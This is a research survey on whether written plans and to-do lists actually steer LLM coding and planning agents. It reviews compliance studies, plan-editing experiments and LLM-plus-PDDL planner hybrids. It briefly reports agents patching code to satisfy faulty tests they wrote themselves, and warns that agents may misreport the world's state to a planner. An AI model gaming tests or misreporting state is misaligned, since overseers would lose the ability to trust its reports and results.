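The to-do list meets the step-structure criterion because the program stores the items in order, even though it does not enforce that order. Standing rules can contain a goal condition that applies to every task, such as "all tests must pass", but they do not list the steps for any particular task. These rules can strongly affect what an agent does, but the control criterion covers only plans. Monitoring requires comparing what happened with what was expected under the plan, and a record contains only what happened.

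LongHorizon-Harness has the same rating for monitoring as an ordinary to-do list, although it checks the work much more thoroughly. Its program guarantees an audit after every round of work, but a model still decides whether the result meets the contract.

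## Whether written plans control what agents do

Most to-do lists and plan files in coding agents reach the model only as text, so their effect on the agent's actions depends on the model. People who say that an agent follows its plan may be making any of three claims, and each needs a different experiment:

| Claim | Experiment |
|---|---|
| The agent acts as the plan describes. | Compare the record of its actions with the plan. |
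| It acts that way because of the plan. | Change the plan, keep everything else the same, and see whether the actions change to match. |
| The plan improves results. | Run the same tasks with and without the plan, and compare success rates. |

An agent that always writes a test before patching will match a plan that puts those steps in that order, even if it never received the plan. A faulty plan can control an agent and make its results worse. A plan might also help an agent that doesn't follow it closely, for instance because it includes tests and the model would otherwise have submitted its first patch.

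### A score for compliance

*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested all three claims with 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, an open-source coding agent. Most of the analysis covers 497 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The runs used four models: GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Devstral-small, a small coding model.

SWE-agent's system prompt contains a standard plan with four phases: navigation, reproduction, patch and validation. The plan is only advisory, and its phases are much the same as the four steps of the repair example. SWE-agent's developers wrote the plan and the researchers wrote the variations, so the study measures how models respond to instructions, not whether they keep to plans of their own.

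A program assigns each action to a phase. Reading files is navigation, and editing the application's code is a patch. Writing or running a new test is reproduction before the first patch and validation after it. Running tests that were already in the project counts as outside the standard plan. The compliance score combines three fractions, with P as the set of phases in the plan and R as the set of phases in the run:

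```
coverage    =  |P ∩ R| / |P|
order       =  (most plan phases that first appear in the planned order) / |P|
fidelity    =  |P| / |P ∪ R|

compliance  =  (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)
```

Suppose an agent reads `pricing.py`, changes the comparison and submits the patch without writing or running a test. It has gone through two of the four phases, in the right order, and has done nothing outside the plan:

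```
coverage    =  2/4  =  0.5
order       =  2/4  =  0.5
fidelity    =  4/4  =  1
compliance  =  0.25^(1/3)  ≈  0.63
```

Skipping a phase lowers the score more than doing extra work does, because it reduces both coverage and order. An agent that goes through all four phases and also runs the shop's old tests has a fidelity of 4/5 and a score of about 0.93, even though running the old tests is good practice. The score doesn't measure quality, so a useless test counts as much as a good one. The labels seem reliable, though, because two of the researchers labelled 320 actions by hand, and their labels agreed almost perfectly with each other and with the program's.

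With the standard plan, Devstral-small followed the phases in order but often ran existing tests as well. DeepSeek-V3 rarely did anything outside the plan but often skipped phases or changed their order. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproduction, and DeepSeek-R1 complied least. Successful runs had significantly higher compliance scores than failed ones for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for the other two models. This difference doesn't show that compliance caused success, because a hard issue can keep an agent from reaching validation, which lowers both its score and its chance of success.

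### Changing the instructed plan

Liu and colleagues then ran the agents under seven other settings:

| Change | Effect on actions | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini kept much of the workflow; the DeepSeek models mostly navigated and patched | fell for all four models, most of all for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Reproduction removed | Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced some bugs, but less consistently than with no plan | fell for all four |
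| Validation removed | some validation remained | fell sharply for GPT-5 mini, slightly for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | GPT-5 mini ran them first, as instructed; Devstral-small navigated first | fell slightly for these two, more for DeepSeek-V3 |
| Summary of changes added at the end | little change for three models | little change for three models, large drop for DeepSeek-R1 |
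| Patch moved before reproduction | DeepSeek-V3 often patched straight after navigating; Devstral-small still reproduced the bug first | about the same for DeepSeek-V3, lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini |
| Standard plan repeated every five steps | compliance rose for DeepSeek-V3 and stayed similar for the others | rose for all four |

A high compliance score is weak evidence that a plan controls an agent. In the first row, Devstral-small went through most of the standard phases in order even when its prompt contained no plan, presumably because of its training.

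The second row is better evidence that plans affect actions. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini still reproduced bugs when the plan left out that phase, but less consistently than when they had no plan at all.

When the researchers moved the patch before reproduction in the plan, Devstral-small mostly kept to the old order. An agent that goes through all four phases in the old order has three of them in the right order under the new plan, which gives an order score of 0.75. Devstral-small averaged 0.75 in its successful runs and 0.71 in its failed ones. These scores need some care because, by the definitions above, a new test written after the patch counts as validation, so an agent that followed the new order could appear to have skipped reproduction.

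Removing the plan hurt DeepSeek-R1 most, although it had followed the plan least. Liu and colleagues suggest that even a poorly followed plan can guide a model's reasoning toward the goal. Without a plan, the DeepSeek models had shorter runs and tended to settle on a patch too early. A plan can therefore influence a model that scores low on compliance.

DeepSeek-R1's results with altered plans are harder to interpret. When the reproduction step was removed from the plan, the model wrote tool calls in the wrong format on 349 issues, and many of those runs ended early. Adding a harmless summary step at the end caused the same problem on 413 issues. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan does more damage than no plan, but for this model much of the damage came from incorrectly formatted tool calls, not from following a bad plan.

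In the to-do list experiments, the list always came with reminders, so it was unclear how much each contributed. Here, reminders that repeated the plan raised success without any to-do tool. But compliance with the plan barely changed for three of the four models, so the reminders may have helped mainly by bringing the agent back to the task. A reminder to keep working on the issue, with no steps in it, might have done as well.

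Results varied from run to run even with the same plan, but when the researchers repeated the standard setting three times, they found much the same patterns among issues with consistent outcomes. Compliance was 13% lower on average on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues that models are less likely to have seen in training, though that comparison covers only 31 issues.

### Plans that the model declares

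Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, studied plans that the models wrote themselves. They compared three conditions:

1. No plan. The agent runs an ordinary ReAct loop.
2. Plan as context. The model chooses a type of plan and writes one, and the same ReAct loop receives it as text.
3. Matching executor. The model chooses a type of plan, and a program passes the task to an executor built for that type.

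The plan is advisory in the second condition, and its structure is enforced in the third. The model can choose from four types of plan. A predefined plan stays fixed, while a sequential plan can change after each step. A hierarchical plan divides the task into subgoals for separate workers. In search, the model writes several plans, the program runs each from a fresh start, and a model acting as judge picks the best run.

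For the second condition, a program checked whether the agent had kept the structure of its plan. Every step that the program could check had to match an action, in the declared order, though the agent could do other things in between. These are the percentages of runs that passed:

| Model | ALFWorld | Mind2Web (websites) | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 27.4% | 44.6% | 25.4% |
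| Qwen3.6-35B | 23.7% | 36.1% | 23.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 21.5% | 28.2% | 12.1% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 22–45%, which leaves out Gemma's much lower result on SWE-bench.

Agents kept longer plans less often. On ALFWorld, the text game about household tasks, the percentages by plan length were:

| Steps in the plan | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 | 36.7% | 36.5% | 49.6% |
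| 6–7 | 21.4% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 8–10 | 0% | 1.2% | 0% |

Some of this decline occurs because one missed step fails the whole plan. If an agent keeps 37% of plans with four or five steps and is equally likely to keep each step, it has about an 80% chance per step. At that rate, it would keep about 23% of plans with six or seven steps, which is close to DeepSeek-V4's result. The other two models fell much further, so they also did worse on each step of a longer plan. The tasks with longer plans may also have been harder.

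The program's check is rough. Two people judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs, and the researchers measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.31 between the program and one person, 0.34 between the program and the other, and 0.35 between the two people, who gave the same answer on 71 runs.

Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as following a plan. One plan for throwing away a heated tomato listed two routes, one starting at the fridge and one at the countertop. The agent opened the fridge and then took a tomato from the countertop, which seems a reasonable use of the plan but doesn't match the listed steps in order. The percentages are therefore better evidence of a general problem than of its exact size.

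### What the matching executors add

With DeepSeek-V4, the success rate on ALFWorld was 0.48 with the plan as context and 0.92 with the best executor. That makes enforcement look extremely valuable, but the two conditions differ in other ways. The full ALFWorld results, in percent, were:

| Condition | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 44.0 | 53.5 | 11.2 |
| Plan as context | 48.0 | 54.0 | 15.3 |
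| Predefined executor | 55.6 | 55.0 | 51.5 |
| Sequential executor | 63.3 | 66.2 | 55.0 |
| Hierarchical executor | 84.0 | 71.4 | 60.0 |
| Search executor | 91.8 | 79.6 | 49.5 |
| Executor for the type the model chose | 72.1 | 66.7 | 56.0 |

The 0.92 comes from using search on every task, but the researchers could identify search as the best type only after testing all four. When the program used the type that DeepSeek-V4 had chosen for each task, success was 72.1%. The model's choices did not seem to suit particular tasks, since shuffling them at random among the tasks would have given an expected success rate of 74.5%.

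Search also gets several attempts. On ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 wrote an average of 3.3 plans per task, and the program tried them all. As a control, Oota and colleagues ran the ReAct agent without a plan three times per task and had the same kind of judge select a run. Success rose from 44.0% to 52.6%, and would have reached 60.0% if the judge had always recognised a successful run. Extra attempts therefore explain some, but far from all, of search's advantage on ALFWorld. They explain all of it on SWE-bench, where three ReAct attempts solved 41.0% of the issues and search solved 40.0%. The hierarchical executor did slightly better, at 44.2%, though it also uses many more model calls than a single ReAct run.

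The predefined executor gives the fairest test of enforcement because it makes one attempt and never changes its plan. Compared with supplying the plan only as context, it gained 7.6 percentage points with DeepSeek-V4, 1 point with Qwen3.6 and 36 points with Gemma. Gemma did so badly in the ReAct loop, with or without a plan, that its gain may come more from avoiding that loop than from keeping to a plan.

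Choosing the best plan type for each task would have raised DeepSeek-V4's success on ALFWorld from 91.8% to 95.3%. This ceiling counts a task as solved if any of the four executors solved it, so it benefits from repeated attempts. Running search three times and counting any success gave 97.8%. Across ALFWorld, Mind2Web and SWE-bench, three attempts with the best single plan type came within 2.7 points of the ceiling or exceeded it. Most of the gap therefore comes from repeated attempts, and there is little evidence that individual tasks need different types of plan.

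An agent may leave most of an enforced plan unfinished. On SWE-bench, the hierarchical executor with DeepSeek-V4 completed about 16% of the steps in its plans within each run's limits, and finished the whole plan for 0.5% of issues. DeepSeek-V4 was still more successful with this executor than with any other. The program enforced the order in which it handed out steps, but the agent could often fix the issue without completing them all.

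None of the models in these two studies was among the strongest available in late 2026. A stronger model might keep longer plans, or it might gain less from a special executor because it already works well in a plain loop.

### Judging a plan by its appearance

A written plan's rated quality is a poor predictor of whether the agent succeeds. A model acting as judge scored plans on ALFWorld from 0 to 3. The plans that DeepSeek-V4 wrote for the ReAct loop averaged 2.84, but the loop succeeded on 48% of tasks. The search plans averaged 2.53, although search succeeded on over 90% of tasks. Across individual tasks, the correlation between plan quality and success was never above 0.18.

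People have similar trouble choosing plans. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people answer multi-step mathematics and trivia questions using plans from language models. A ReAct agent based on GPT-4o worked through the same plans, receiving one step at a time. Both the people and the agent did better with plans than without. But when a question had two plans, the one people preferred was often not the one that helped people more. People's preferences, models' preferences and the agent's results each predicted the more helpful plan at most 63% of the time.

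Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts with unhelpful plans. The steps were often valid, but the person or agent had carried them out badly. A low success rate therefore doesn't show that the plan was wrong or that the agent ignored it.

### Editing a plan during a run

The most direct test of whether a written plan controls an agent is to change the plan halfway through a task. *Don't Lose the Thread* (Zhu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent suited to this test. The agent stores a plan with the status of each subgoal, along with facts it has verified. When its context becomes cluttered, it can clear everything except its instructions, the task and this stored memory. If someone edited the stored plan just before a reset, the agent's input would no longer contain the original.

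Zhu and colleagues' main experiments measured how often agents succeeded, not how they responded to edited plans. On GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 60.2% correctly in a plain ReAct loop and 65.0% with the memory tools. The agent also saves facts and clears its context, so the gain may not come from the plan.

The effect of an edit would probably depend on when it is made. Just after planning, the agent has few observations that could conflict with the change. If someone changed the repair plan so that it targeted the invoice code after the agent had seen the faulty comparison in `pricing.py`, the agent would have a reason to reject the change.

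Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, made changes of this kind to a smaller unit, the reasoning written just before an action. Their agent had to archive unlocked files and leave locked ones alone. They made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, had the model write its reasoning for each, and swapped the two texts. The small model Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in none of the 114 pairs when given the reasoning written for the same history, but in 43 when given the reasoning from the other history. Changing the history while keeping the reasoning the same affected whether the agent moved the file in at most two pairs. Qwen3.5-9B behaved much the same.

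Changing only the statements about the lock in the reasoning altered the move in just one pair. The action seems to depend on the conclusion about what to do next, not on the stated facts. In the repair example, changing "the comparison leaves out exactly 100" might have little effect if the text still ended with "now fix `pricing.py`".

The effect was less consistent when the lock had changed during the task. Swapping the reasoning still redirected Qwen3-8B but made little difference to Qwen3.5-9B. The experiment tested a decision made immediately after the reasoning, so it doesn't show that a plan written at the start of a run still controls the agent's actions forty calls later.

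To see how a plan's influence changes over time, Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, asked an ALFWorld agent to write a plan before its second action. They then replayed the same actions and observations with and without the exchange that contained the plan, and compared the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes while processing the text. Their measure of the difference is 0 when the two states point in the same direction. For Llama-3.1-70B, it was 0.453 before the first action after the plan and 0.110 before the second, about a quarter as large.

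That drop doesn't prove that the model stopped using its plan. After the first action, both versions contain the agent's response to the plan, and that response may repeat parts of the plan. The histories also differ in length, and the study compares hidden states rather than the actions the agent chooses. In a small exploratory test with Qwen3-32B, the difference grew over time instead.

Mehta and Datta also tested whether keeping the plan is enough when the scaffold shortens the transcript. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs with its full history and 22.0% when it kept only the system prompt and the four latest messages. When it also kept the exchange containing the plan, it succeeded in 20.7%. These are only totals from a single set of runs, but they fit the view that a plan needs the surrounding observations to be useful.

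Training can also reward a model for using what it has written. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Knowing What to Solve Before How*, trained models to analyse a mathematics problem before planning a solution. Because a model might write a fluent analysis and then ignore it, they rewarded plans that agreed with the analysis. Their method gave the best results on 39 of 40 measures, across four base models and five sets of problems. These results show that the training as a whole helped, but not how far the analysis controlled the plan. The study also tested models on mathematics problems rather than agents using tools.

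### When it makes sense to depart from a plan

A plan written before the work starts can be wrong or unnecessarily detailed, so a good agent should sometimes depart from it. GPT-5 mini seems to do this. On easier issues, where the description is often enough to locate the bug, it usually goes straight from navigation to patching. On harder ones, it reproduces the bug more often. As a result, it followed the plan slightly more closely in failed runs than in successful ones, though the difference could be due to chance. Treating every skipped phase as a failure would penalise the model for adjusting its effort to the problem.

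*From Plan to Action* also reports cases where following the plan made results worse. Each model solved between 4 and 16 issues consistently without the plan but not with it. The plan's first step was to reproduce the bug, and the agent often wrote a faulty test and then kept patching the code to satisfy it. Without the plan, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The researchers warn that a model might write the correct patch because it had seen the fix in training, in which case skipping the test would reflect memory rather than good judgement.

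Research on web agents supports the case for revising plans. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) compares plans before and after the agent has explored a website. After one revision, perfect matches with the steps in human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% for plans in ordinary language, but the agents completed substantially more subgoals. A comparison with the original plan or a human one would not have shown this improvement.

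An enforced plan can also allow changes, as the sequential executor does. Oota and colleagues' results, in percent, show that this doesn't always help:

| Task set and model | Fixed plan | Plan revised during the run |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, DeepSeek-V4 | 55.6 | 63.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.6 | 55.0 | 66.2 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma 4 | 51.5 | 55.0 |
| SWE-bench, DeepSeek-V4 | 37.2 | 39.5 |
| SWE-bench, Qwen3.6 | 30.3 | 23.9 |
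| SWE-bench, Gemma 4 | 24.7 | 17.0 |

On ALFWorld, where agents often have to search for objects, revising the plan helped all three models. On SWE-bench, it helped DeepSeek-V4 slightly at most and was associated with worse results for the other two. One possible reason is that an agent that doesn't understand the bug well can replace a reasonable plan with a worse one.

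## Language models that write input for symbolic planners

When a plan is only text in a model's input, no program can work out in advance whether its steps would succeed. A classical planner can do this, but someone first has to describe the problem in a formal language. Several systems use a language model to write that description, then search for a plan with a symbolic planner, which works on formal descriptions such as PDDL files. These hybrids have the explicit goals and operators that most language-model agents lack, so they show what it takes to supply them.

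### From a request to a plan

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *LLM+P*, describe a pipeline that many later systems resemble:

1. A person writes the domain file, with the operators.
2. The language model receives a problem in ordinary English, along with one worked example. It writes the problem file, with the initial state and the goal.
3. Fast Downward, a classical planner, searches for a plan.
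4. The language model translates the plan back into English, or a robot carries it out.

Suppose a developer reports the discount bug and mentions having already added a test for it. With the repair operators supplied, the model only has to write this:

```
(define (problem discount-bug)
  (:domain repair)
  (:init (test))
  (:goal (verified)))
```

The planner would return `locate`, `patch`, `verify`. The language model chose neither the steps nor their order.

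Liu and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 20 problems in each of seven domains. In Blocksworld, the pipeline solved 90% of the problems, while GPT-4 solved 30% when it wrote the plans itself. Without the worked example, the pipeline solved no problems in any domain. Most of its other failures came from faulty problem files, such as files that left out an initial fact and made the problem unsolvable. *LookPlanGraph* (2025) reports the same weakness in household robot tasks, where small errors in the files, such as putting a carton inside the floor, often made planning fail.

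Newer models translate more reliably. In *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026) tested six models on goals that video-game testers had written informally, and all six translated more than 92% of them correctly. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) reports that problems written by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 almost always worked in standard domains but matched the reference problems less consistently, which suggests that a file can work without describing quite the same problem.

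Large problems are also harder for models to translate into PDDL. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, found that Gemini 3 Flash wrote correct files for up to 100 blocks when the description covered the blocks line by line. But one sentence can describe 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in a single stack, and the PDDL for that problem takes tens of thousands of lines. Jiang and colleagues therefore have the model write a short Python program that generates the file. With this method, their best models stayed accurate as the problems grew. The program only prepares the planner's input, whereas the model's code in Thought of Search took part in the search.

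### Building the problem through tool calls

When a model writes a whole file at once, an early mistake may go unnoticed until the planner fails. In *Integrating the Unified Planning Framework via MCP with Large Language Models*, a workshop paper from the 2026 planning conference ICAPS, Saraiva and Kirste instead give the model tools to declare an object, an initial fact or a goal, and to undo a declaration. The Unified Planning library stores the problem and checks each change against a domain file supplied by a person. On the repair problem, it would reject `(tested)` because the domain has no such fact, but it would accept `(test)` even if nobody had written a test.

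The researchers compared the two methods on 2,550 problems from three standard domains. These are the percentages of problems that did not exactly match the reference:

| Model | Whole file at once | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 (122 billion parameters) | 7.06% | 0.24% |
| GPT-OSS (120 billion parameters) | 5.53% | 0.59% |

The library rejected 1,612 of about 93,000 tool calls, and 43% of the rejected calls would have made the problem inaccurate. Runs that used a tool for declaring a complete problem in a single call were still 99.5% accurate, so small steps may matter less than the checking and the structured format. The descriptions came from templates, so the results provide little evidence about vague or incomplete requests.

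### Proposals and critics

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a different division of work, called LLM-Modulo, in which the language model writes a complete plan and external checkers called critics accept or reject it. If any critic objects, a program collects the objections and sends them to the model, which tries again. For PDDL problems, the main critic can be VAL, a program that checks whether a plan is valid. If VAL rejected a repair plan because it had no test, the model could add `write-test`.

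A sound critic rejects every invalid plan, but the model may never propose a valid one. In one experiment, the model solved 82% of Blocksworld problems within 15 rounds of feedback. When the researchers disguised the names of the actions and objects, it solved only about 10%, because it had trouble producing plausible candidate plans.

Kambhampati and colleagues accept that an ordinary planner uses far fewer resources on problems it can solve. They argue for critics because people can add them one at a time, and because critics can check requirements that a planner's input language cannot express. They also point out that automated programming has no ready-made solver and so already relies on this kind of loop. One example is a coding agent that keeps editing until the tests pass, with the test suite as the critic.

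### A valid plan that goes wrong

Kambhampati and colleagues write that a plan that passes VAL is "guaranteed correct by its model", where "its model" means VAL's description of the actions. In LLM+P and the tool-call system, a person supplies that description. If a language model writes it instead, the guarantee is weaker.

In *Benchmarking LLM Pipelines for Natural Language to Automated Planning Models*, Tantakoun, Muise and Zhu had nine language models write about 100 domain files from English descriptions of the facts and actions. With the two better methods, about 93% of the files had no errors that a PDDL parser could detect after up to three rounds of correction. The actions' preconditions and effects were much less accurate, averaging about 64 and 70 respectively on F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and extra items. Tantakoun and colleagues suggest that preconditions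 are harder because descriptions tend to state effects but leave preconditions implicit. Some of the mismatches may be harmless differences in wording, which is why *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) compares preconditions and effects by meaning instead.

Suppose a language model writes the repair domain correctly except that it forgets that `patch` deletes `verified`. The shop's old tests passed this morning, so `verified` is true at the start. The goal is for both `patched` and `verified` to be true at the end. The planner finds a plan with two steps:

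| After | State according to the written operators | State according to the correct operators |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `verified` | `verified` |
| `locate` | `located`, `verified` | `located`, `verified` |
| `patch` | `located`, `patched`, `verified` | `located`, `patched` |

VAL accepts this plan because VAL reads the same domain file. In the real shop, the agent changes the comparison and stops. Nobody has written a test for an order of exactly $100, and no test has run on the new code. With the correct operators, the same planner would have returned all four steps.

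Researchers can catch such errors by checking plans against a reference domain, but someone who has just had a language model write their domain file has no reference.

Example plans can partly take its place. *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) describes using VAL to check known good plans against the newly written domain. If a good plan fails, the language model receives the error and revises the file. This would expose a `write-test` operator that does not add `test`, but not the missing deletion. Nothing in the repair domain requires a fact to be false, so leaving `verified` true cannot make a good plan fail. Finding that error takes a known bad plan, such as `locate`, `write-test`, `patch`, `verify`, `patch`, which VAL would wrongly accept under the faulty domain.

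Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, studied repairs based on both good and bad test plans. The best language model had an F1 score of 87, compared with 49 for a symbolic repair program. But in that setting the repaired domains passed only 82% of their tests on average, and 6% in one domain.

Silent failures of this kind may be uncommon. *AlgoPilot* (2026) reports a test in which GLM-5 failed 607 times with one type of prompt. In 218 cases it didn't produce the required files, and in the other 389 the planner found no plan. None of the failures was a valid plan that turned out to be wrong. This may be partly because leaving out an initial fact, or a fact that an action should add, usually makes a problem harder to solve, so the planner finds no plan and somebody notices. Leaving out a precondition or a deletion makes the problem easier,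 and the planner still returns a plan.

### Operators in ordinary language

Kumar and Rana (2025), in *Model-First Reasoning LLM Agents*, still have the language model describe the actions first, but drop the formal language and the planner. They first prompt the model to list the relevant entities, the properties that can change, the actions with their preconditions and effects, and any constraints, without proposing a solution. They then prompt it for a plan that uses only this description, and no program checks the description or the plan.

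For the repair, the description might include "Patching the code makes earlier test results out of date." If the language model omitted that sentence, it might still plan to rerun the tests because it has general knowledge of software, whereas a classical planner has no such knowledge. But the model could also write the sentence and then produce a plan that disregards it, which a classical planner cannot do with an operator.

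The evidence for the method is thin. Kumar and Rana rated constraint violations by hand in selected examples, giving the method "low", chain-of-thought prompting "medium", and ReAct "medium-low". They acknowledge that the method does not guarantee correctness.

### Planning without the planner

Early results suggested that language models couldn't plan reliably by themselves, which was a reason to pass the search to another program. On PlanBench, a set of planning problems from 2023, GPT-4 solved about a third of the Blocksworld tasks, which had at most five blocks, and hardly any once the names were disguised. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (2024) found that models often did better by writing PDDL for a planner than by planning directly.

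Three later studies gave language models the PDDL files and compared them with classical planners:

| Study | Problems | Best result for a language model | Best classical planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goebel and Zips | 93, in five domains | 63.4% | 97.8% |
| Göbel and colleagues | 102, all in Blocksworld | 66.7% | 85.3% |
| Corrêa and colleagues | 360, in eight domains | 68.1% | 65.0% |

The problems differ in difficulty, so the comparison that counts is the one within each row.

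Goebel and Zips (2025) tested nine models against Fast Downward in *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* OpenAI's o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended thinking tied for the best score. Both solved every Blocksworld and elevator problem, but only one of 19 problems about robots tidying a house.

Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in two conditions. In the direct condition, it wrote a whole plan and, if the plan was invalid, started again without being told why. In the step-by-step condition, it chose one action at a time in a simulator, saw the resulting state and could go back to the start. With 180 seconds per problem, the direct condition solved 65 problems, the step-by-step condition 68 and Fast Downward 87. The difference of three between the two conditions could easily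 be chance, because each method ran only once per problem. The step-by-step condition also used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution as the direct one.

Göbel and colleagues suggest that the simulator helped so little because it showed whether an action was possible, but not whether it brought the goal closer. On six problems, the model stopped after wrongly or prematurely concluding that no solution existed, and the direct condition solved four of those six. A coding agent can learn more about what is wrong from a failing test. The researchers propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal, which h-add provides in a classical planner. The language model also solved five of the 15 problems that Fast Downward failed to solve, in one condition or the other.

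Stronger models have since overtaken the planners on some problems. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created new tasks with up to 477 blocks and plans of over 1,000 steps. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which they added in a later version of the paper, solved 245 of 360 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, a winner of the 2023 planning competition, solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and the older planner LAMA solved 204, while GPT-4.1 solved only 20. When random strings replaced all the names, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, so familiar words explain little of its success. It did badly in some domains, solving 16 of 45 tasks about planetary rovers, compared with LAMA's 34.

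Jiang and colleagues found worse results for direct planning, with models falling to 20% or below at 30 blocks. But they used smaller models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and described the problems in English instead of PDDL.

The planners still need far less hardware. Each ran on a single processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs over 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory. The results weaken the case for leaving the search to a planner, but not the case for having operators and a checker, since Corrêa and colleagues supplied the operators and had VAL check every plan.

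### What complete operators would require

Most everyday tasks have no predefined operators, and writing complete ones may be impractical. The repair operators, for instance, do not specify which edit to make, so whatever carries out `patch` must choose it.

In *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, Daneshi, Patra and colleagues accept this limit and let language-model agents carry out the planner's actions. In their travel example, the planner decides that someone must book a flight and a hotel, and an agent chooses which ones. Listing every airline, departure time and layover as operators would make the planning problem enormous, and the agent can't know the options until it queries a booking service. In the repair, a planner could likewise hand `patch` to a coding agent.

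An agent can complete its own step and still spoil the plan, for example by booking a flight that doesn't fit the rest of the schedule. After each booking, a monitoring module checks for such conflicts. If it finds one, an agent updates the facts in the PDDL file and the planner makes a new plan. Daneshi and colleagues warn that agents may misreport the state of the world, which would make the planner start from false facts. They also suggest letting agents propose changes to the domain file, so a coding agent that noticed the outdated test results could supply the missing deletion.

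Robots have the same difficulty connecting facts to the world. *UniDomain* (2025) describes a system that learns PDDL domains from demonstrations. Misidentified or mislocated objects caused 53% of its failures during use and missing operators or facts caused 33%, and better search would not have fixed either problem.

Symbolic planners are therefore most useful where a few stable rules cover most of what matters, as in deliveries or elevator control. In software repair, if the planning operators require a test run after the last edit and a program enforces the plan, a hybrid can guarantee that the agent runs the tests. Whether the patch is right still depends on the language model and the tests.

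### Ratings

The first column covers LLM+P and the tool-call system when they return a plan without carrying it out. The ratings for LLM-Modulo assume that VAL is its critic. The last column covers Daneshi and colleagues' travel system.

| Criterion | LLM+P and tool calls | LLM-Modulo | Model-First Reasoning | Planner directing agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct structure | met by code | met by code | left to the model | met by code |
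| Goal condition | met by code | met by code | left to the model | met by code |
| Action model | met by code | met by code | left to the model | met by code |
| Step structure | met by code | met by code | left to the model | met by code |
| Choice by foresight | met by code | left to the model | left to the model | met by code |
| Control | absent | absent | absent | left to the model |
| Monitoring and revision | absent | absent | absent | left to the model |

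The ratings do not measure accuracy, so the faulty repair domain would get the same ones as the correct domain.

LLM-Modulo is hardest to rate on foresight. VAL predicts each plan's outcome, and the program rejects any plan that fails this check. But it accepts the first plan that passes, so it compares alternatives only if the language model proposes more than one.

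## Arguments over whether the text is the system's plan

Experiments can measure how closely an agent follows a written list, but they don't settle whether the list is the agent's plan. A sceptic could argue that it isn't:

1. A system has a represented plan only if it holds a goal condition, an action model, and a plan that controls its actions.
2. When an agent built around a language model writes thoughts, to-do lists or plan files, its program handles them as text and provides none of these three things.
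3. So such agents have no represented plans.

The argument doesn't apply to hybrids with a symbolic planner, whose programs have both a goal and operators. It fits most coding agents fairly well, because their programs can't determine whether "Fix the comparison" would achieve anything. But to draw a conclusion about the whole agent, the sceptic also has to assume that nothing inside the language model counts, and much of the disagreement is about that assumption.

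### Planning judged by behaviour

One objection is that planning doesn't require any particular structure. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith counts a system as an agentic planner if it forms plans and carries them out "in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of models of the world". His standard example is a person planning and taking a trip. A system qualifies if assuming that it plans predicts its behaviour well enough, so it doesn't need a separate objective function, and some cases may be hard to judge. Carlsmith includes the game-playing programs AlphaGo and MuZero, excludes thermostats and balls rolling downhill, and is unsure about AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft.

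The philosopher Daniel Dennett relied on behaviour even more. He held that if treating a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires predicts its behaviour well, the system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in *AI Wellbeing*). *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes the general view, interpretationism, as covering intentions too. Dennett still thought that there are objective patterns in human behaviour that can be described only in terms of beliefs and aims. In a thought experiment discussed in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), Martians predict everything people do from physics alone, but in Dennett's view they would miss these patterns.

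Neither view requires explicit structure. But the sceptic's definition covers only represented plans, and an agent could plan without one. On Dennett's view, the agent that repaired the discount bug without a list may well have intended to run the tests, but a user still wouldn't know where to find that intention or how to change it. Carlsmith's definition also supports the sceptic in one respect, because merely generating plans doesn't meet it. A model can write an excellent business plan on request without using it to choose its own actions.

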